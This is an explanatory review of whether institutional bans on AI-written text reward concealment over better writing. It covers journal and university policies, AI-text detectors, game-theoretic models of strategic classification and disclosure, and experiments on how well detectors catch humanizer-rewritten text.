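# Do bans on AI-written text reward concealment instead of better writing?

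## How rules against AI-written text are enforced

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, schools, journals and online platforms have had to decide how to handle text that people produce with generative AI. Some forbid it, others allow it if the author discloses it, and a few ignore the origin and judge the result. Institutions that forbid AI text need a way to identify it, and all the available methods are imperfect. This leads to the claim that bans reward concealment, because the texts that get through are the ones that hide their AI origin well, which aren't necessarily the good ones. The check gives students and authors a reason to remove signs of AI use, but no reason to get the facts right.

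### Rules about origin, declaration and quality

A provenance rule treats a text differently because AI wrote some or all of it, regardless of its quality. Columbia University's *Generative AI* guidance bars students from using AI on an assignment or exam without the instructor's clear permission, and the university handles a breach much like plagiarism. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, English Wikipedia adopted such a rule on 20 March 2026, when its volunteer editors voted to prohibit the use of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) to create articles. Editors may still take an LLM's suggestions for polishing their own prose. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, required people submitting position papers, which argue for a view, to write the text substantially themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral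 changes.

Few journals ban AI-written text outright. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified 5,114 highly ranked journals by their AI policies as of January 2025. Only 27 prohibited AI-written text, among them the *Journal of Numerical Mathematics*, whose editors reasoned that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. Another 1,529 had no identifiable policy, and two let authors use AI without disclosing it. The remaining 3,556 had a disclosure rule, which allows AI use if the author declares it.

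Since then, policies have moved towards disclosure. He and Bu counted the *Annals of Mathematics* among the 27 that banned AI text, but its *Submission Guidelines* now require an AI use declaration in every manuscript. Authors who took an idea or proof from an AI tool must describe it and say where it appears in the paper. The *Science* journals had dropped a ban earlier, as Times Higher Education reported in *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. Universities often combine bans and disclosure rules. Under the University of Oxford's *AI use in summative assessment* policy, the person who sets an assignment states what AI use is acceptable, students declare that use on a prescribed form, and anything beyond it counts as cheating.

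A quality rule holds text to the same standard whether a person or an AI wrote it. Google excludes or demotes sites that mass-produce unoriginal content of little value to users, "no matter how it's created". In guidance published soon after ChatGPT's release, Google (2023) argued that nobody would have responded to a flood of poor human writing by banning human writing. The *Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists* similarly holds its authors responsible for any factual errors, coding errors or plagiarism that AI introduces, and lets them choose whether to disclose that they used AI. The closest equivalent in education is at the University of Sydney (2024), which announced that it would divide assessment into secure, in-person tests and "open" assignments. Staff may not restrict AI in open assignments, according to a university presentation of the policy.

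### The signals

Detectors, the enforcement method that attracts the most attention, are programs that estimate from a text's wording alone whether AI wrote it. The NeurIPS chairs used a commercial detector called Pangram, which splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the share of its windows that are flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that every window looked at least partly AI-written, which can happen even if AI didn't write every word.

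Results depend heavily on settings that the enforcer chooses. When the chairs cut the windows to about 100 words, so that a few AI sentences would not condemn a long passage, the share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter windows also missed more AI-written text. All ten papers that the chairs had generated with ChatGPT as a test scored at least 90% with the long windows, but only seven did with the shorter ones.

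A watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI provider adds to a model's word choices, and anyone with the secret key can test for it. Watermarking requires the provider's cooperation, and a school can't use it without access to the test. A missing watermark is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since the text may have come from a model that doesn't add one.

Asking authors to declare AI use takes almost no effort, but the answers are only as reliable as the authors are honest. In a full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. One journal in their collection, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, does not ask for declarations because its editors cannot screen for AI consistently enough to check the answers.

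Human readers also look for signs of AI use. The grounds for suspicion in a 2024 policy at the Athenaeum of Ohio, a seminary in Cincinnati, include a marked change in a student's style and a strong overlap with what AI typically produces for the same assignment. The cues can be as slight as those in the title of *'Curly quotation marks' and 'Americanisms'* (2026), a report in the student newspaper Cherwell on how Oxford detects AI use. Some people write like that without AI, so under Wikipedia's guideline *Writing articles with large language models*, signs of style alone do not justify sanctions, and editors are to check whether the text meets the encyclopedia's content policies.

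Process evidence shows how someone made the text, such as through drafts, edit histories, keystroke records, or an oral examination on the content. Its advantage over other kinds of evidence is that rewording the final version does not produce a history of having written it. But honest writers have to keep records in case somebody asks for them.

Institutions disagree about how much weight to give AI detectors. Columbia calls a detector's result "a guideline and not a grading metric". Cal Poly's *Rationales for Updates to Academic Integrity Policy* describes detector results as too unreliable to establish misconduct by themselves. Oxford lets staff raise a suspicion only through marking or university-endorsed detectors, and as of 27 October 2025 it had endorsed none. NeurIPS gave detector scores much more weight. Its chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions and requested proof of compliance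 with the policy for 123 more. A score of 0.9 was enough for rejection, with no ordinary right of appeal. A score of 0.5 was enough if the author had denied using AI or had declared nothing, and 22 papers were rejected on this basis. An author with the same score who had admitted to some AI use faced no penalty on that ground. Authors asked for proof had to provide a version history with checkpoints before and after the AI edits and show that the AI had added no substance of its own.

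### Filtering and adaptation

The claim that such checks select for concealment can mean two things. It can mean that the checks filter texts, so the ones that pass differ as a group from the ones submitted. It can also mean that writers learn about the checks and change what they do. The effect of filtering can be calculated once the error rates are known, but the effect of adaptation depends on how writers respond.

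A detector's detection rate is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200, and students have rewritten 100 of those 200 to hide their origin. The rates below are invented for illustration; measured rates vary with the detector and the kind of rewriting.

| Essays | Submitted | Share flagged | Flagged | Passed |
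|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI text | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Rewritten AI text | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Human text | 800 | 1% | 8 | 792 |
| All | 1,000 | | 98 | 902 |

The detector catches 90 of the 200 AI essays and wrongly flags 8 honest ones. Rewritten essays make up half of the AI essays submitted but 90 of the 110 that pass, or 82%. In this filtering sense, the claim that bans reward concealment is true almost by definition whenever rewriting lowers the detection rate. The detector is still useful, since AI essays make up 20% of all submissions but only 12% of those that pass.

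The false accusations look tolerable here because AI essays are common. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were written by AI, and half of those were again rewritten, the same detector would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 10 honest students, so more than half of its accusations would be false.

To add quality to this example, suppose that 50 of the 100 plain AI essays are sound, and that within each group the detector is as likely to flag a sound essay as a poor one. If 50 of the rewritten essays are also sound, half of the AI essays are sound both before and after the check. If rewriting damages some essays and only 40 of the rewritten ones are sound, the share of AI essays that are sound falls from 45% before the check to 42% after it. If the people who rewrite also check their facts, so that 60 are sound, the share rises from 55% to 58%. Filtering can therefore leave a pool made up largely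 of hidden AI text while changing its average quality by a few points in either direction.

Adaptation can have a much larger effect. In the example, someone who hands in plain AI text has an 80% chance of being flagged. Rewriting the text cuts that to 10%, and writing the essay unaided cuts it only a little further, to 1%. Under the same rule and detector, the results depend on how the 100 plain AI users respond. If they all switch to rewriting, the detector catches 20 of 200 AI essays and misses 180. If they all write their own essays, 100 AI essays remain and the detector misses 90.

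### Better in what sense

In these disputes, "better" writing can mean writing that is more accurate, that readers like more, or that shows more of the author's own learning or judgement, among other things. Rewriting can improve a text in one sense and make it worse in another. Erik Ofgang, who teaches writing, tried several humanizers (tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors take it for human writing) for Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers*. The results were arguably more natural, with contractions and fewer stiff phrases, but they also contained nonsense. ChatGPT had written that *To Kill a Mockingbird* loomed large in the imagination, and a humanizer changed this to the novel "dwarfing" the imagination. Neither version would have shown a teacher whether a student had read the book.

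Institutions differ in how much weight they give to a text's quality and its origin. Wikipedia's editors worry mostly about accuracy, and they warn in their guideline that an LLM can alter a sentence until the cited sources no longer support it. Google wants pages that are useful to the people searching. For both, origin is at most a proxy for qualities that somebody can in principle check directly. A school assigns an essay to find out what the student can do, so who wrote it is part of what the teacher is assessing, and a flawless essay by someone or something else shows nothing about the student. The NeurIPS chairs are somewhere in between. They object that polished AI text can drift from what its authors meant, that reviewers then have to check it, and that it becomes unclear who deserves the credit.

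The complaint that rules about a text's origin ignore its quality is strongest when the concern is accuracy and weakest when it is learning. But concern for learning does not by itself justify relying on detectors. The University of Sydney has the same concern, but its *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* states that "Any unenforceable restriction damages assessment validity". The university therefore tests learning under supervision, for instance in exams and interactive oral assessments, and does not try to police AI use in other assessments.

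### What would count as evidence

Someone who faces a rule about AI text can write without AI, declare the AI use, conceal it, or improve the text. Concealment includes stylistic laundering, which is the removal of known signs of AI style, by hand or by machine, to hide a text's origin. It also includes paraphrase attacks, which reword a text while keeping its meaning in order to defeat a detector or watermark. A strict provenance rule bans AI text whatever its quality, so improving the text doesn't make it comply. Declaring the AI use doesn't either, unless the rule has an exception for it.

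Removing the signs of AI use sometimes also improves a paper. arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, suspends authors for a year over what its scientific director calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). This includes invented references and stray chatbot remarks left in the text. An author who finds and removes invented references before submitting avoids the penalty by making the paper more accurate, while deleting a stray remark only makes the author harder to catch.

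The claim that bans reward concealment instead of better writing gains support if AI users hide more once a rule or detector arrives and their texts become no more accurate or informative. It gains more if judges who do not know the texts' origin rate the AI texts that passed no higher than those the check removed. It loses support if people return to writing for themselves, start to declare their AI use, or think harder about what they submit because they have to rewrite it. Even if careful cheats get past a check, it may be worth having if it stops the laziest submissions. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in 2023 because so many people were pasting its guidelines into a chatbot and sending in the result, and it reopened once its editors believed they could tell the difference. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who recount the case in *AI-Generated Text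 and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human from machine writing for long.

Successful concealment and honest compliance look alike from outside. In the essay example, the number of flags falls from 98 to 28 if the plain AI users take up rewriting and from 98 to 19 if they stop using AI, so a dean who saw only the count could call either a success. Estimates for whole fields have a related weakness. He and Bu infer the amount of AI text in journals mainly from how often certain adjectives appear in abstracts, so authors who remove those adjectives lower the estimate without using less AI. Studies avoid this problem when the researchers know who or what wrote each text. Records of the writing process and anonymous surveys can partly avoid it.

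## When a rule makes people improve and when it makes them hide: the models

In the essay example, a dean could not tell whether students had stopped using AI or had learned to hide it. A student's choice between the two depends on the drawbacks and benefits of each. Strategic classification, a field between computer science and economics, studies how people change what they submit when they know the rule used to judge them. Most of its models deal with loans, spam, admissions or grades, so they need some adapting to apply to AI text.

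### Adapting to a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Contestant sees the rule and may alter the case before submitting it, at a cost that both players know. Contestant wants the case accepted without spending too much, and Jury wants its verdicts to be right about the unaltered case. In the paper's opening example, a school admits pupils by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people aim at it.

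Books are a simple case because each number of books has a price, and moving from one number to another costs the difference. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues show how to find a rule that is nearly as accurate as any rule can be against people who adapt. It ranks cases by price and raises the threshold by the amount people would pay to reach it. If 100 books mark a promising home and parents would buy up to 50 more to secure a place, the school should require 150. Families with 100 books will buy the other 50, and families with fewer will not. The school then identifies the promising families correctly, but those with 100 books have to buy 50 that nobody reads. A university could do the same with a detector by flagging texts more readily, so that an essay passes only if it looks more human than most human writing. Honest students would then have to rework their own prose.

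With more complicated cost functions, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds a similar result for locally optimal rules, which no small change can improve. These are worst-case results, and a particular detector may still do well.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviews of places, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses revenue by removing a link, because the message no longer does its job, but loses almost nothing by changing the number of words. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and when these assumptions were partly wrong. Many signs of AI style are as easy to change as the word count. A writer can drop an adjective that chatbots favour and lose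 nothing, so a rule that relies on such signs is easy to get around. Keeping the rule secret helps only for a while, because details leak and outsiders can work out the rule from its decisions.

This model doesn't account for improvement, because it measures Jury's accuracy only against the case as it stood before any change. A student who responds to a rule by writing a better essay therefore counts as gaming the rule.

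### Which effort a rule can draw out

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model people who can respond to a rule by improving as well as by gaming it. Their main example is a teacher who sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. The student has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the three.

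Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark alone and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. Each shortcut is then the quickest way to raise its own mark, but matching an hour of studying on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher can therefore still get the student to study by weighting the marks sensibly, which with these numbers means counting each for less than two-thirds of the grade.

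If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points, 24 minutes of each would match an hour of studying, leaving 12 minutes for more cheating. No grading scheme based on these two marks could then make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a rule can draw out one kind of effort only if no mix of other efforts takes less time and does at least as well on everything the rule measures. If any rule that never penalizes higher marks can draw out that effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

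These models assume that the teacher knows how much each kind of effort raises each mark, and that students respond optimally and always gain from a higher score. A detector with a cut-off is different, because a text that is safely below the threshold gains nothing from a lower score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to such pass/fail rules and to people who do not fully understand the rule.

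The theorem implies that no rule based only on the final text, however it weights the criteria, will get a student to write their own essay if AI text with some rewriting takes less effort and matches that essay on everything a teacher can measure in the final text. The teacher needs another measure that improves when the student writes the essay but not when they rewrite AI text, such as an oral exam on the essay's content.

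### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by comparing people's average true quality before and after they respond to a rule. The rule encourages improvement if the average rises, and gaming if it stays the same or falls.

Their example is a company that hires programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants who learn of this contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company gets better applicants. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, applicants raise their chances of being hired without gaining any skill. The company's records can show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

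In their main theorem, Miller and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove that designing good incentives is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. Anyone with a method that always finds a rule that makes people improve, where one exists, could use it to work out the direction of cause and effect between any two linked traits. Observation alone cannot generally settle that, though experiments can. The proof assumes that changing a cause in some way can always raise its effect. Miller and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to design good incentives without some causal reasoning, but not that good incentives are impossible.

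Whether a rule on AI text improves writing depends on whether the things people do to avoid a flag also make the text better. Checking references improves an arXiv paper, but deleting stray chatbot remarks does not.

A rule based only on a symptom can still raise true quality. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which this happens because people find it easier to change a cause and its symptom together than to change the symptom alone. A ban enforced by style could work this way if rethinking the argument were the easiest way to lose the style. A cheap humanizer prevents this because it changes the style alone with almost no effort.

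### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these forces interact. A pass is worth 15 units to a student, and writing the essay unaided takes effort equal to 10 units. A student caught with AI text loses the 15 and receives a penalty of 20.

| Option | Cost | Chance of getting caught | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write it oneself | 10 | 0% | 15 − 10 | 5 |
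| Plain AI text | 1 | 80% | 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 20 − 1 | −14 |
| Rewritten AI text | 2 | 20% | 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 20 − 2 | 6 |

Rewriting AI text to hide its origin gives the student a payoff 1 higher than writing the essay. If rewriting were not available, the ban would succeed, because submitting plain AI text has such a low payoff that the student would write the essay. Raising the 80% catch rate for plain AI text to 100% would not change the student's decision, because that rate does not affect the choice between writing and rewriting.

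Undetected rewriting leaves the student 8 better off than honest work (10 − 2), and getting caught leaves the student 35 worse off than passing (15 + 20). Honest work is therefore the better choice once the detector catches rewritten text more than about 23% of the time (8/35). At the example's 20% catch rate, rewriting is only slightly better, and the student would be indifferent if the penalty rose from 20 to 25 or the cost of rewriting rose from 2 to 3.

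A quality check can also make honest work the better choice. If the teacher takes 3 off the value of rewritten text that gets past the detector, hiding yields 0.8 × 12 − 4 − 2 = 3.6, and the student is better off writing the essay. This depends on the rewritten text being worse than the student's own. A weaker writer whose own essay would also lose 3 gets only 2 from honest work, and is still better off hiding.

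The quality check also changes what people do when they hide AI use. Suppose the student can repair the flaws in the rewritten text, which subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. Under the ban alone, the student does not bother, because the repair lowers the payoff from 6 to 5.5. With the quality check, the payoff is 5.5 for repaired text, 3.6 for unrepaired text and 5 for honest work. The student's best choice is then to submit better AI text and hide its origin, which might satisfy an editor but not a teacher.

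### When a ban deters

A defender of bans can reply that the detector in the example is too weak, and that institutions can make a ban work by making hiding worse for people than complying. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models this reply. The three earlier papers let the evaluator choose only the rule, and this one adds an audit that catches fakes with some probability and a penalty for people it catches. People gain nothing by faking once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what they stand to lose, reaches what faking saves them. In the essay example, the chance needed is 8/35, the same 23%.

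They illustrate the result with a loan applicant who can qualify by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by misreporting assets, at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than getting the loan. If the lender detects 5% of false reports, lying has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The same rule applied to the same kind of applicants can therefore lead to gaming at one institution and improvement at another, purely because enforcement differs. So evidence that students at one university hide their AI use does not show that bans backfire everywhere.

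Enforcement also affects students differently depending on how hard they find the writing. With a 20% catch rate and 35 at stake, the expected loss from getting caught is 7, so students who can write the essay with an effort of 9 or less comply and the others rewrite AI text. If honest work takes a student more effort than the pass is worth, that student will respond to successful deterrence by dropping out instead of writing. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that when people differ in how much they stand to lose, an institution that has to pay for its audits should usually stop before it has deterred everyone. Some remaining concealment therefore doesn't prove that a check has failed.

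The most serious complication is false accusation. The essay example assumed that honest writers are never flagged. With a false positive rate of 1%, honest work yields 4.65 instead of 5, and the detector has to catch about 24% of rewritten essays to deter rewriting. Deterrence depends on the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate, which has to be about 23 percentage points. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, enforcement beyond the point that deters gaming does only harm, because it deters nobody else and increases false accusations.

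Heavier penalties can make up for weak detection, but they do more harm to students who are falsely accused. With a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that catches only 11% of rewritten essays still deters if the penalty rises from 20 to 65. The honest student's expected loss from false accusations then rises from 0.35 to 0.80. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an institution that bears none of this harm prefers severe penalties and little detection, while one that takes it into account prefers milder penalties and more detection.

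Some students face a much higher risk of a false flag than 1%. In the example, a student gains nothing from honest work once the false positive rate reaches 14%. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites an early test in which detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers. That test measured the first generation of tools, not current ones. But a student whose honest essays often trigger the detector has a reason to disguise text that no AI wrote, so a ban can produce concealment even among people who obey it.

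### Adding the option to declare

A disclosure rule lets the student in the essay example declare AI text, a fourth option that costs 1 and needs no disguise. Declaring beats rewriting if the teacher gives declared text more than 7/15, or about 47%, of the credit for a normal essay. Below that, the student hides the AI use.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, build a fuller model of this choice for platforms that host videos, images and other content and take a commission on creators' earnings. The platform decides whether to require creators to declare AI use and how heavily to punish those it catches hiding it. Each creator then produces one item. A human-made item has quality 1 and costs *c*. An AI-made item has quality *v*, which can be above or below 1, and costs a fraction *δ* of *c*. The detector is correct with probability *β*.

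Viewers value content labelled as AI-made at only a fraction *f* of its quality. This fraction differs between creators and is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so some have audiences that hardly mind AI and others have audiences that detest it. If the platform catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers discount the item by a further factor *k*, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. With a commission rate of *r*, the creator's payoffs are:

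- No AI: (1 − *r*) − *c*
- Declared AI: (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*
- Hidden AI: (1 − *r*)[(1 − *β*)*v* + *β*(*fkv* − *p*)] − *δc*

When all three options are in use, creators whose audiences most dislike AI do the work themselves, those with the most tolerant audiences declare their AI use, and those in between hide it. Creators in this middle group benefit from using AI because their audiences accept it somewhat, but not enough to make declaring it worthwhile.

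Creators choose AI partly because it saves them money. The platform gets a share of their revenue but none of that saving, so it loses money when they switch to cheaper content that viewers value less. A duty to declare AI use discourages some of this switching. Wu and colleagues find that the duty raises the platform's profit only when both the quality of AI content and its cost advantage are moderate. In their figures, they set the detector's accuracy at 60%, the commission at 30%, *k* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.5. If AI also halves the cost of production, their formulas imply that the duty raises profit when AI quality is between about 0.64 and 1.36 times human quality. Below that range nobody uses AI, and above it the label reduces the content's value too much.

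The platform's best penalty also depends on how good AI is. The table shows this penalty and the resulting shares of creators for a platform that does require declarations, calculated with the same values. The penalty is given as a multiple of the revenue from one human-made item.

| AI quality (human = 1) | Best penalty | No AI | Hidden AI | Declared AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
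| 1.5 | 0.31 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

Wu and colleagues describe this as a move from strict deterrence to partial screening to no enforcement. But with these values, the penalty rises until AI quality reaches 1.3, stays level, and then drops to zero at about 1.88. Deterrence weakens in the middle stage because hiding becomes more attractive while the penalty stays the same. The platform could raise the penalty enough to stop all hiding, but that would also drive away valuable AI content on which it earns commission. If AI cuts production costs by more than about 97%, which is conceivable for text, the middle stage disappears and enforcement ends abruptly.

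Better detection does not raise the platform's profit either, so the platform has little commercial reason to improve its detector. While AI content is poor enough for the penalty to deter all hiding, the detector's accuracy has no effect on profit. Once AI content is better than that, greater accuracy lowers profit, because viewers discount good content when it is identified as AI-made.

The duty to declare always increases transparency and reduces creators' total profit. Its effect on quality depends on whether AI does better work than people. With the values above and AI quality at 0.8, the duty raises average quality from 0.93 to 0.96, because some creators return to making things themselves. With AI quality at 1.5, it lowers average quality from 1.48 to 1.34, because it pushes creators away from AI when AI does better work.

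Of these models, this one comes closest to the claim that rules about origin suppress good AI content, but it does not show that hiding makes content worse. Wu and colleagues give all AI content the same fixed quality, and creators cannot rewrite it to improve it or to fool the detector. They also assume that human creators whom the detector wrongly flags can win an appeal at no cost. The platform relaxes enforcement because it earns money from AI content, whereas a school does not.

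The viewers' discount is an assumption too. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), YouTube says that declaring AI use does not limit a video's reach or eligibility to earn money, and Spotify says that it does not rank content lower for responsible disclosure. These policies remove a penalty the platforms might have imposed, but viewers can still avoid labelled content.

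### What the payoffs leave out

In all of these models, people obey a rule only when doing so leaves them better off. Real students may also care about honesty or about what they learn. In the essay example, hiding is ahead by only 1, so students will write the essay themselves if they value the learning at more than 1 or would feel more than 1 worth of guilt about cheating. A ban that students consider fair may strengthen these motives, and false accusations may weaken them, but the calculations above include neither effect.

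The effect of a rule also depends on how other people behave. *Mathematical Modelling of Ethical AI Use in Higher Education* (2026) describes a game in which students either use AI responsibly, which takes effort but brings learning, or use it opportunistically for a short-term advantage. Each student does better by doing what their peers do, so the game has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody is responsible and one in which everybody is opportunistic. Both can occur under the same rule and penalties. A ban might therefore hold if it is introduced before hiding is common, but fail if it is introduced later.

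Deterrence also depends on how likely students think they are to be caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the institution announces its audit policy and that everyone knows the odds of detection. Students rarely know how often a detector catches rewritten text. If they think the rate is 10% when it is 30%, they will hide their AI use even though honest work would serve them better. If they overestimate the rate, the ban will work until enough of them find out.

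## Experiments on rewritten AI text: detection and quality

In the essay example, honest work became the better choice once the detector caught more than about 23% of rewritten essays. Tests of real detectors have found rates from 2% to nearly 100%. Fewer researchers have studied whether rewriting improves or worsens a text.

### Detection of humanized text

The lowest detection rates come from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026). The study used 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, some from 2013–2015 and the rest from 2023–2025. An AI model rewrote each abstract twice and also wrote a fresh one based on the article. Pangram, the detector that the NeurIPS chairs used, missed about 3% of the fresh abstracts, and its competitor GPTZero missed about 15%. After a commercial humanizer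 rewrote every version, both detectors missed at least 96% of the AI abstracts.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, got very different results with the same two detectors. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. A humanizer then rewrote all the AI passages. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages and missed only a few more of the short ones. GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones.

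Two smaller tests fall in between. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, mainly studied human readers but also ran detectors on 30 articles an AI model had written under instructions to disguise their origin. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, tested detectors on AI-written student essays that the more fluent humanizers had reworked. All three work at Pangram Labs, which sells Pangram. The table's Pangram figure for their test is for a research detector they had trained partly on humanized text.

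| Test | Humanized text | Caught by Pangram | Caught by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues | Student essays | 97% | 35% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Passages in six genres | Nearly all long passages | About half or less |
| Russell and colleagues | 30 non-fiction articles | 90% | 47% |
| Karr and colleagues | Academic abstracts | 2–3% | 4% |

A company's test of its own detector against a competitor's deserves some suspicion, but Jabarian and Imas, who declare no financial interest, also found Pangram far ahead. In the essay example, even GPTZero's 35% detection rate would deter rewriting. At a 4% rate, hiding AI use has a payoff of 11.6, compared with 5 for honest work, and the penalty would have to rise from 20 to 185 to remove that advantage.

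The choice of humanizer probably explains much of the disagreement. Jabarian and Imas tested one tool, Karr and colleagues tested another, and humanizers vary widely in how well they evade detection. *Humanized but Still True* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard that ran 11 commercial humanizers on the same 33 AI-written texts in October 2026 and scored the results with seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave texts from the least effective tool a 13% probability of being human and texts from the most effective one 96%. A school's detection rate therefore depends on which tools its students use, which the school will rarely know.

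Dedicated humanizers also hide AI text better than chatbots do. In *Humanization of AI-generated abstracts in oral radiology*, two humanizers cut the average AI score of chatbot-written abstracts from 71–86% to 3–13%, about the same as the human originals. When a chatbot disguised the abstracts, the average was at least 87%. Russell and colleagues had the AI model disguise its own articles, which may be why GPTZero still caught nearly half of them.

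Detection also depends on the kind of text. The research organisation Epoch AI tested mid-2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words, without a humanizer. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that AI models wrote in response to a simple request. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. They missed 5% or less of the imitated fiction but 24% to 29% of the imitated scientific writing, so Karr and colleagues may have picked a genre that is especially hard for detectors.

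All these figures will go out of date. In 2024, Perkins, Roe and colleagues reported in *Simple techniques to bypass GenAI text detectors* that the accuracy of six detectors fell by 17.4% on modified AI text, and they advised against using the detectors to decide misconduct cases. Today's leading detectors catch nearly all AI text that nobody has tried to disguise, but evasion has improved as well. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) cut the detection rate of a recent version of Pangram from 77% to 24% with little loss of quality, at up to 30 times the usual cost per text. Jabarian and Imas expected this race between detection and evasion and recommended regular public audits of detectors, modeled on bank stress tests.

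### Edited text and honest writers

Karr and colleagues also looked at people who use AI to polish their own writing. When the AI model rewrote abstracts without seeing the articles, Pangram flagged 64% of the results for the older papers and 80% for the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest author who edits with AI is more likely to be punished than a cheat who uses a humanizer.

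Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rule. The AI model was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, and it was not limited to correcting grammar, so some of the flagged wording was its own. Under a strict provenance rule, the flags are correct. Under a rule that allows AI polishing, an author could reasonably think the rewrite was permitted. The experiment did not test how often detectors flag text in which AI has only corrected the grammar.

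When an author has an AI model rework an abstract under a rule that permits it, Pangram is more likely than not to flag the text. A humanizer like the one in this experiment would cut that chance to a few per cent, so even authors who follow the rule have a reason to hide their AI use. The NeurIPS chairs weakened this incentive by being more lenient, up to a point, with authors who had declared some AI use.

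The leading detectors rarely flag text written without AI. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015 or any of the 495 human-written passages in Epoch AI's test. Originality.ai flagged 4% of Epoch AI's human passages, most of them fiction. At a cut-off of 0.5, Jabarian and Imas measured false positive rates of 0% for Pangram, 0.1% for Originality.ai and 0.7% for GPTZero, while an older open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages. They suggest that an institution set the highest false positive rate it can accept, such as 0.5%, and then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. Pangram was the only detector in their test that met the 0.5% limit without missing much more AI text.

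In an early test, detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native English writers, but this is no longer true of every detector. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken English-language tests, more often than others.

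Flags on recent human-signed text are harder to interpret because nobody can check whether the authors used AI. Pangram flagged 15% of the original 2023–2025 abstracts and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 2% for chemistry and 27% for theology. Karr and colleagues connect high scores with long words and academic vocabulary. But theologians presumably used plenty of both in 2013–2015, and neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from those years. AI use is at least as good an explanation for the recent flags.

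Training a detector to catch humanized text can increase false flags. When Masrour and colleagues added humanized samples to their detector's training data, its detection rate on humanized essays rose from 73% to 97%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.4%. When they also added error-filled output from the worst humanizers, the false positive rate reached 6%.

### Human readers as detectors

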